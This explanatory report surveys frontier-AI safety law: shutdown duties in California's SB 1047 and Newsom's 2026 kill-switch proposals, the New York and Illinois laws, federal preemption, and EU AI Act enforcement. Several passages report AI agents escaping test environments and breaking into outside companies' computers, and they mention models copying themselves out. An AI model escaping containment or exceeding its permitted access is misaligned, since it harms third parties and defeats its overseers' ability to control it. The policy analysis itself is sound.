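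State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, SB 1047, to prevent "critical harm" from models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It also covered versions of those models that were fine-tuned (trained further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime.

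A developer would have had to write a safety framework before training a model and test it before release. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have had to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

### What "full shutdown" meant

The developer had to have the shutdown capability in place before it started training the model. A full shutdown meant ending the model's training. It also meant stopping the model and all its "derivatives", to the extent that the developer controlled them.

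Derivatives included exact copies, copies built into other software, and copies altered after training, for example by connecting them to new tools or removing their safeguards. They also included fine-tuned copies below the threshold for counting as a new model, although the text, read literally, covers these only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That was probably a drafting mistake, because most fine-tuning costs far less.

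Suppose a company runs a covered model on its own servers and sells a coding agent built on it. The company also lets a hospital group run a copy on the hospitals' servers, and it has published the weights of an older covered model. In a full shutdown, it would have to stop the public service, the coding agent and any training in progress, but not the downloaded copies of the older model, which it does not control. It is less clear whether the company would have to stop the hospitals' copy, because the bill did not define control. That would probably depend on whether the contract and the software let the company switch that copy off.

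Shutting down a model can itself do harm. The bill required the developer to consider, "as appropriate", whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. For example, if a power company relied on the model to balance its network, the developer might warn it first, or cut off other customers before it. But the bill did not require a warning, a backup system or a shutdown in stages, and it gave no guidance on how to weigh a possible blackout against the danger from the model.

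The developer decided when to shut down a model, but its safety framework had to describe in detail when it would carry out a full shutdown, and it had to follow that framework. No official could order a shutdown directly. The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke the law and ask a judge for an injunction, which could in principle have required the company to shut down the model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also impose a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

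A matching duty applied to operators of very large computing clusters, meaning machines linked by a fast network that could together perform at least 10^20 operations per second, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer and establish whether it intended to train one. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any computers the customer was using to train or run models.

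This second capability would have mattered most when a developer had lost control of its model or refused to stop it. It was also the only part of the shutdown rules that could affect a published model, because someone might run a downloaded copy on a large rented cluster. But the bill did not specify when an operator should use the capability, and it did not require the operator to consider the effect on critical infrastructure.

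### The dispute over open weights

*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version of the bill, lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Several technology companies and labour organisations supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and a coalition of other industry associations opposed it.

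Opponents objected most to the bill's possible effect on open-weight models. A duty to shut down every copy, including downloaded ones, would in effect have banned developers from publishing model weights. The final text avoided this by limiting the duty to copies the developer controlled, but this excluded the copies that are hardest to stop.

Another part of the bill still gave open developers reason to worry. It required developers to consider a model's derivatives when deciding whether the model was safe to release, and to test what could happen if someone modified it. A company that published weights would therefore have had to take reasonable care even against users who removed the safeguards. Anyone who spent enough on fine-tuning would have become a developer with their own duties, but if they spent less, the original developer might still have been responsible for what the modified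 copy did.

Supporters could reply that the bill demanded only reasonable care, not a guarantee, and that it excluded harm from information easily found elsewhere. That is a good answer for most models. But if a model could help someone build a biological weapon once its safeguards were removed, the bill would probably have prevented its developer from publishing the weights. Whether that counts against the bill depends on how much one values the benefits of open models, which outsiders can study and adapt without the developer's permission.

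Other critics feared that the bill would hurt start-ups. Wiener's office replied, on a California State Senate web page, that the duties applied only to a "handful of extremely large AI developers" and that start-ups and business customers had no new obligations. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew the same conclusion from the thresholds and called the bill the best light-touch bill California was ever going to get. The bill's text supports them on direct duties, since a start-up that spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model would have had none. It could still have suffered, though, if large developers had stopped publishing the models it relied on.

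Legislators revised the bill repeatedly. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, a later committee analysis, proposed removing a "limited duty exemption", which let a developer avoid most of the duties if it determined in advance that its model would not be dangerous. It also proposed outside audits from 2028, which the final text brought forward to 2026. Legislators dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, leaving a nine-member board to approve the state's updates to the thresholds. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the looser duty of reasonable care.

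### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom's veto message, which CSIS quotes, criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. In *California's AI Contradiction*, the R Street Institute, a think tank sceptical of AI regulation, also quotes his arguments that regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science" and that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a system, regardless of how people used it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'* (2026), he was also concerned about stifling innovation.

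The criticism about small models was partly valid. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations at which the bill applied, but the minimum cost of $100 million would have changed only with inflation, so a cheap but dangerous model would have remained outside the law. The same criticism applies to the law that Newsom signed a year later, which also has a threshold of 10^26 operations.

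Newsom's complaint that the bill regulated even basic functions is weaker. The same model may draft emails for one customer and search for software flaws for another, so its developer cannot make it safe by looking only at the emails. None of his reasons for the veto is an argument against being able to switch a model off.

### What passed instead

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to advise on a better law. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out in June. According to CSIS's summary, it recommended greater transparency, evaluation by outside experts and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener wrote a new bill, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which was mainly about transparency. Newsom signed it a year to the day after his veto.

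Companies were more divided over SB 53 than over its predecessor's shutdown rule. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

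These large developers must follow their own frameworks, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal obligation. If a company commits in its framework to withdraw a model under certain conditions and fails to do so, the Attorney General can sue. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge in February 2026.

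New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. According to CSIS, an early version would have required third-party evaluation and barred developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk. The bill also covered some cheaper models trained to imitate larger ones, probably because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a powerful one.

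Most of this was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass agreed changes, called a chapter amendment. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, repeals and replaces the earlier text, so descriptions of the act from 2025 are often wrong about the current law.

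The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses California's test for what the law covers. This replaced the original test, which combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents. It also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, as Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That office could make the requirements more detailed without a new law, and no Californian agency can do this to the same extent under SB 53.

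Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California and New York had removed. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as the only US law that requires AI developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. The auditor must report any failures to comply and can also face penalties. CSIS warns that such penalties could discourage the small research groups that now do much of this work. The audit mainly checks whether a company does what the law and its own framework require, and the auditor cannot veto a release.

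| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Broadly the same developers, and their auditors |
| Safety framework | Required and public | Required and public | Required and public |
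| Third-party evaluation | Optional; the developer discloses whether it used one | Optional; the developer discloses whether it used one | Mandatory |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The California and New York laws also differ in timing and penalties. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while New York's rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones.

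These sums are small for the companies concerned. A developer with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the main duties, would pay at most 0.2 per cent of it for a single violation in California. SB 1047's maximum for a first violation would have been at least ten times as high, but it would have applied only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

The laws may also cover few models. Using May 2026 estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the American one. The true number is probably higher, because developers often keep secret the information outsiders need to estimate training compute.

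None of the three laws requires a shutdown capability or lets an official order a shutdown, and none imposes duties like SB 1047's on operators of computing clusters.

### Where nine frameworks agree

CSIS tabulated the requirements of the three state laws and six other texts to see which ideas had lasted. The six were SB 1047, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the Seoul commitments, a model law proposed by Anthropic, and the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The comparison runs to June 2026.

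All nine texts require developers to write a safety framework, publish at least an edited version of it, assess their models' dangerous capabilities and take steps to reduce the risks. Every text except Anthropic's also includes security measures, such as protection for model weights. Most protect whistleblowers, but the RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments do not. The texts differ more on incident reporting, and the Michigan bill would let developers decide whether and how to report an incident.

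Only SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. CSIS found nothing similar in the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan, and concluded that the idea lacked significant support. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have considered SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. According to CSIS, EU legislators never considered mandatory shutdown authority, although the AI Act lets the Commission order a company to withdraw a model.

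The agreement among the nine is less impressive than it looks, because their drafters did not work independently. Many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups took part, and CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on the bills that followed. SB 53 has no shutdown duty, so a bill modelled on it will lack one too, whatever its sponsors think of the idea.

The absence of a shutdown duty from the state laws is better evidence about politics than about whether such a duty would work. No state had tried one, so legislators had no failures to learn from. They knew that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and that industry had fought even milder measures, such as compulsory outside evaluation. The comparison also ended just before July 2026, when models broke out of their test environments and the politics changed.

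### The federal attempt to override the states

While states passed these laws, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried to block such laws. They first attached a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large package of the president's priorities. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when distributing AI funding.

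On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The president cannot repeal state laws, so the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and set out ways to withhold federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. Newsom's office responded the same day with *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (Governor of California, 2025), which argued that the order threatened laws protecting the public, including children and the elderly.

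The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with getting Colorado, Utah and Texas to repeal or narrow some of their AI legislation. But Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order was issued, and Illinois passed its law the following year. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress nonbinding recommendations for a light federal law that would override existing and future state laws on AI. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft published that June, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years and create federal safety duties.

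One argument for a single national rule is that a frontier model is usually the same product in every state. States introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. To track them all, a company has to spend money on lawyers that it could spend on research or safety, which may be harder for a small company. The administration also argues that heavy regulation would weaken the United States in its competition with China. There is also a democratic argument, because a California law can change what Texans are able to use even though they have no vote on it.

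The states reply that Congress has passed no law to replace theirs, so overriding them now would leave developers bound mostly by their own promises. CSIS also points out that the state laws serve aims in the administration's own AI Action Plan, such as protecting models against attack and preventing their use to make weapons. On this view, the states are testing rules that Congress could later adopt.

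The figure of 1,200 bills overstates the burden on frontier developers because it includes bills on every AI subject. The laws on catastrophic risk come from three states and share most of their definitions. Where they differ, a company can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours and hires an auditor for Illinois will meet the corresponding requirements in California and New York. Inconsistent rules would become a much more serious problem if two states gave a developer orders that it could not obey at the same time.

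Newsom urged Congress to adopt California's approach as a national "floor", a minimum that states could still exceed, according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and "kill-switch" framework*. The March 2026 recommendations would have set a ceiling that states could not exceed. Much of the dispute over preemption is about whether federal law should be a floor or a ceiling, and about how much it would require.

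### September 2026: Newsom reopens the shutdown question

After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and attacked outside companies, Newsom returned to the idea he had vetoed. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes in the law. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described the order as a change of position in response to growing public alarm, and noted that the recommendations could be the basis for a special session of the legislature.

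The order told officials to study a kill switch but did not require any company to build one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the switch among four proposals under consideration, and says an independent body would have to keep checking that it worked. Such a body might also place staff in the companies' laboratories to conduct regular audits, and would verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies file under state law.

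The remaining proposal was to widen the definition of a critical safety incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a company might not have to report that its agent broke into another company's computers if nobody was hurt.

The order also sped up two laws that Newsom had signed the week before. SB 813 sets up a system for approving independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Neither makes evaluation compulsory for frontier developers the way Illinois does, but together they could supply the auditors that a mandate would need.

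Newsom conceded that a kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to". The agencies consulted four outside experts and published their report on 16 November. It proposed requiring developers of large systems to demonstrate that they could shut their models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also proposed letting the state order a company to stop if it failed to contain a dangerous system.

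UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal under which officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would investigate afterwards.

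This goes further than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. That bill let the developer decide when to use its shutdown capability, unless a judge intervened, whereas the new proposal would let an official decide first and a judge review the decision later. That is faster, but it makes a mistaken order more harmful, because customers could lose a service for days before a court heard the case. The requirement to use the least restrictive measure would help if, for example, officials could suspend one dangerous feature and leave the rest of the model running.

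Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the power would apply when a developer "cannot or will not" contain its system. An order can deal with a company that will not act, but a company that cannot stop its own model needs help from whoever runs the computers. SB 1047 addressed that case with its duty on operators of computing clusters. An order would also be hard to confine to California. It might cut off people in other states and countries, just as the federal order to Anthropic in June 2026 cut off many more users than intended. That would strengthen the argument for leaving such decisions to the federal government.

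The report also recommended other ways to tighten SB 53. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and licensed auditors would test models against state standards. To keep the auditors independent, the state might assign them to companies instead of letting companies choose. A METR employee had told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

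All of this needs legislation. In late November Newsom asked legislators to pass his administration's draft within 30 days, before he left office. By early December four legislators had drafted bills based on the report, and Newsom was planning another executive order so that agencies could start preparing before any bill passed, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The new legislature convenes on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law, will probably decide whether to call a special session.

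## 2025 to August 2026: the EU's rules for the most capable models take effect

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them or penalise companies for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The 2026 postponement of the high-risk rules changed neither date.

Every developer that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, inform the companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The duties to test, report incidents and protect the model against theft apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risk is, roughly, a risk of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that could spread widely through the products built on a very capable model.

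Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They replace their best models so often that the later deadline probably applies to few of the most capable ones.

### How a model enters the strictest class

Under Article 51 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a model belongs in the class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent, whatever its training compute.

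As the best models improve, the definition becomes harder to meet, but the threshold stays at 10^25 unless the Commission changes it. The presumption therefore covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. Companies plan large training runs and reserve the computers well in advance, so they usually know early, and the Commission may hear about a model months before anyone can use it.

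The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The developer might show, for example, that an expensive training run produced a model that did poorly on every relevant test. The developer must meet the duties while the Commission considers the argument.

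The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission considers the criteria in SpringLex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models*, which include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a wide reach if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use it. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

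The Commission can use this power on a small model trained to imitate a large one only if it finds out about the model, because developers have no duty to announce models below 10^25.

### Article 55's four duties

The developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use;
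- record serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

Publishing a model's weights does not remove any of these duties. The Act exempts some open models from documentation requirements, but not those that pose systemic risk, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes.

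Article 55 does not specify which tests developers must run, what result counts as a pass, or how much risk is acceptable. Most developers rely on a code of practice for those details.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* and published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), explains how a company can meet Article 55.

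A company must complete a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing it. The framework describes how the company will assess and reduce risks, and who is responsible. It also sets trigger points, such as a certain amount of training compute, at which the company will run quick tests during development. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

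Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks its own model might create.

**Risk tiers.** For each risk, the company normally defines tiers of danger, based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's present abilities. In a hypothetical example for cyberattacks, a model is in the first tier if it helps a beginner use known attack programs, the second if it can break into an ordinary company's network unaided, and the third if it can break into a well-defended power grid. If the company's best model is in the first tier, the framework must estimate when a model will reach the second and describe the safeguards it will then need.

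The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin because tests can miss abilities. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

This resembles the Seoul commitments, and the company still chooses its own tiers and decides what risk is acceptable. But the Code requires measurable tiers, which addresses the vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found in the earlier frameworks. The AI Office can also read the full framework and question it, which no government could insist on under the Seoul commitments.

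Before release, the company sends the AI Office a **model report** covering the model and its risks. The report must justify the decision to release the model and state what would make that justification fail. It must also describe the tests and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can look at the model's behaviour as well as its scores. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first.

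The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. If officials find the report unconvincing, they have to use their powers, perhaps after millions of people have gained access to the model. The company must generally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

**Outside evaluation.** A company must have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to its own staff's testing. It can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model whose risks it has assessed and found acceptable. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any.

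The first exception means outsiders don't have to repeat tests on minor updates, but the company itself makes the comparison that determines whether it applies. The second exists because few organisations can test for risks such as biological weapons. Companies could also use it to avoid outside testing by offering evaluators poor terms, although the AI Office could ask to see how they had searched for evaluators.

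In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the AI Act obliges companies to use external experts for very capable models, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. This slightly overstates the law. Article 55 requires evaluation without saying who must do it. The requirement to use external experts comes from the Code, so a company that has not signed it might argue that its own testing is enough.

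**Security.** The company must say which attackers it intends to keep out, including outside groups and its own employees, and protect the model's weights against them. This duty lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

**Monitoring after release.** The company must keep checking whether its assessment still holds. It might study logs while protecting users' privacy, pay people who find flaws, or search forums for signs of misuse. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with few safeguards. It may not sue them for good-faith research that follows its rules. The ban on lawsuits matters because outsiders who find a problem after release may have no contract with the company that protects them.

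**Incident reports.** The time limit depends on the harm and starts when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

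The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The limits of two, ten and 15 days match those for high-risk systems. The five-day limit is most likely to apply when a model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers, because such an incident may not kill anyone or disrupt a power station.

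### What signing changes

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. When the Commission first published the list in August 2025, xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, it should explain how its measures compare with those in the Code, and it may receive more requests for information and access to its models. A signatory can expect the Commission to focus on whether it follows the Code. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

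So Meta can choose different safeguards, but it has less certainty that the Commission will accept them, and it is unlikely to avoid scrutiny this way. The choice could still be reasonable for a company that publishes model weights, since the Code's methods for monitoring use work best when the developer hosts the model.

### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

The Commission had spent the previous year discussing companies' methods with them in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. These remain its "first tool of choice", according to the Commission document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to go further when these dialogues are not enough.

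Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. In each request, it must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to evaluate it. This would let officials test a model without relying on the developer's choice of tests. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Commission was building secure test environments for this purpose.

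Article 93 covers remedies. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three things that it can request from a developer:

- measures to comply with the Act's general duties for developers of general-purpose models;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU;
- restriction of the model's supply, or its withdrawal or recall.

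Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. This may be the most useful outcome for both sides, because the company avoids losing its market and the Commission gets a precise promise that it can enforce.

The Commission can fine companies that intentionally or negligently break the rules, mislead it, refuse it access to a model or ignore a request under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, whereas California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million.

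### How close this comes to a shutdown order

Under Article 93 the Commission "requests" measures, but a company that ignores a request can be fined. In practice, the Commission can order a company to stop offering a model in the EU, even if the company believes the model is safe. The Commission can require mitigation only if an evaluation has raised serious concern, but the article does not state that condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. It requires only that those measures be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission could argue that it can have a model withdrawn without evaluating it first. A company would probably challenge that in court.

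The power is less suited to an emergency. The recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product inspections. These normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, although the authority can act first in urgent cases. Article 93 does not require developers to build in a way to shut a model down, and it sets no deadline for compliance. If a developer refused to comply, the Commission could fine it but could not shut the model down itself.

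The power also covers only the EU market. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes the Act's definition of making a model available as supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market" as part of a business. If an evaluation showed that an American company's model could break into hospital networks, the Commission could have the company block customers in the EU. But the company could keep serving everyone else, and an attacker in another country could still use the model against a hospital in Lyon. The company could also keep running the model internally.

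Blocking by territory is at least easier than excluding people by nationality, which the US government asked Anthropic to do in June 2026. Companies already use payment details and internet addresses to restrict their services by country, although some users would get round the block.

A withdrawal also would not affect published weights that people had already downloaded. The Act defines "recall" and "withdrawal" only for AI systems, so it is unclear what recalling a model means. If a court applied the systems definition of recall, which can include disabling use, a developer might have to cut off every European product built on the model, including software whose makers had done nothing wrong.

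The restriction to the EU market limits the Commission's other powers less. It can ask an American company how it tests its models in California, and fines depend on worldwide turnover. No frontier developer would lightly give up 450 million potential customers, so the threat of withdrawal from the EU market may change what a company does everywhere. This bargaining power works only while the company values that market more than the freedom to continue what it is doing.

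### A small office

Unit A3, which supervises the most capable models, is one of six units in the AI Office. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico, gave 37, and by late September the New York Times reported about 40. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. Since the New York Times figure is barely higher than the earlier counts, 38 was probably the unit's total size, not an increase.

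The whole AI Office employs about 145 people, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The article also reports researcher Théophile Touzet's estimate that supervising the most capable models would take more than 150. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the campaign group Pour Demain similarly recommended at least 160 by 2030. EU pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for experts. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a career official with a doctorate in neuroscience who had mostly worked on telecoms policy.

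Forty people can read reports from a dozen or so developers and ask good questions. It would be much harder for them to run their own evaluations of several frontier models at once, each covering four kinds of risk. They can hire outside experts to run these evaluations, and the scientific panel can warn them about particular models, but the unit's staff must still judge the results and defend their decisions against a large company's lawyers.

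Even with more staff, the Commission would have to decide what to investigate first. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Dagens PS that it should not base this decision on headlines or spend all its enforcement effort on cybersecurity and loss of control. Her warning matters because the office that checks for those dangers also enforces the rules on fundamental rights, and its staff is so small that every investigation delays another.

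### Enforcement up to December 2026

The rules were first tested in July 2026, before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. Both companies had told the Commission before the news became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

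The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal dialogues. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", a term used elsewhere in the Act for requests that companies may decline to answer, but Mondaq treats those sent to model developers as binding.

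On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. Regnier did not say that a recall was planned.

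Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI and that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Virkkunen defended the Act in general terms that autumn, saying that the EU would keep enforcing it, that it already had the tools to deal with systems that escape control, and that the rules covered a model's whole life cycle.

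Her last point is disputable. The Act generally exempts testing before release, so the Commission may have to show that the companies breached a duty that applies during development. Virkkunen's answer also addresses the law's scope, whereas Voss was mainly complaining about how fast the Commission used it. The record partly supports both of them on speed. The Commission sent its first requests three weeks after its powers began, which is quick for a new regulator, but it took months to send its detailed questions about the July incidents.

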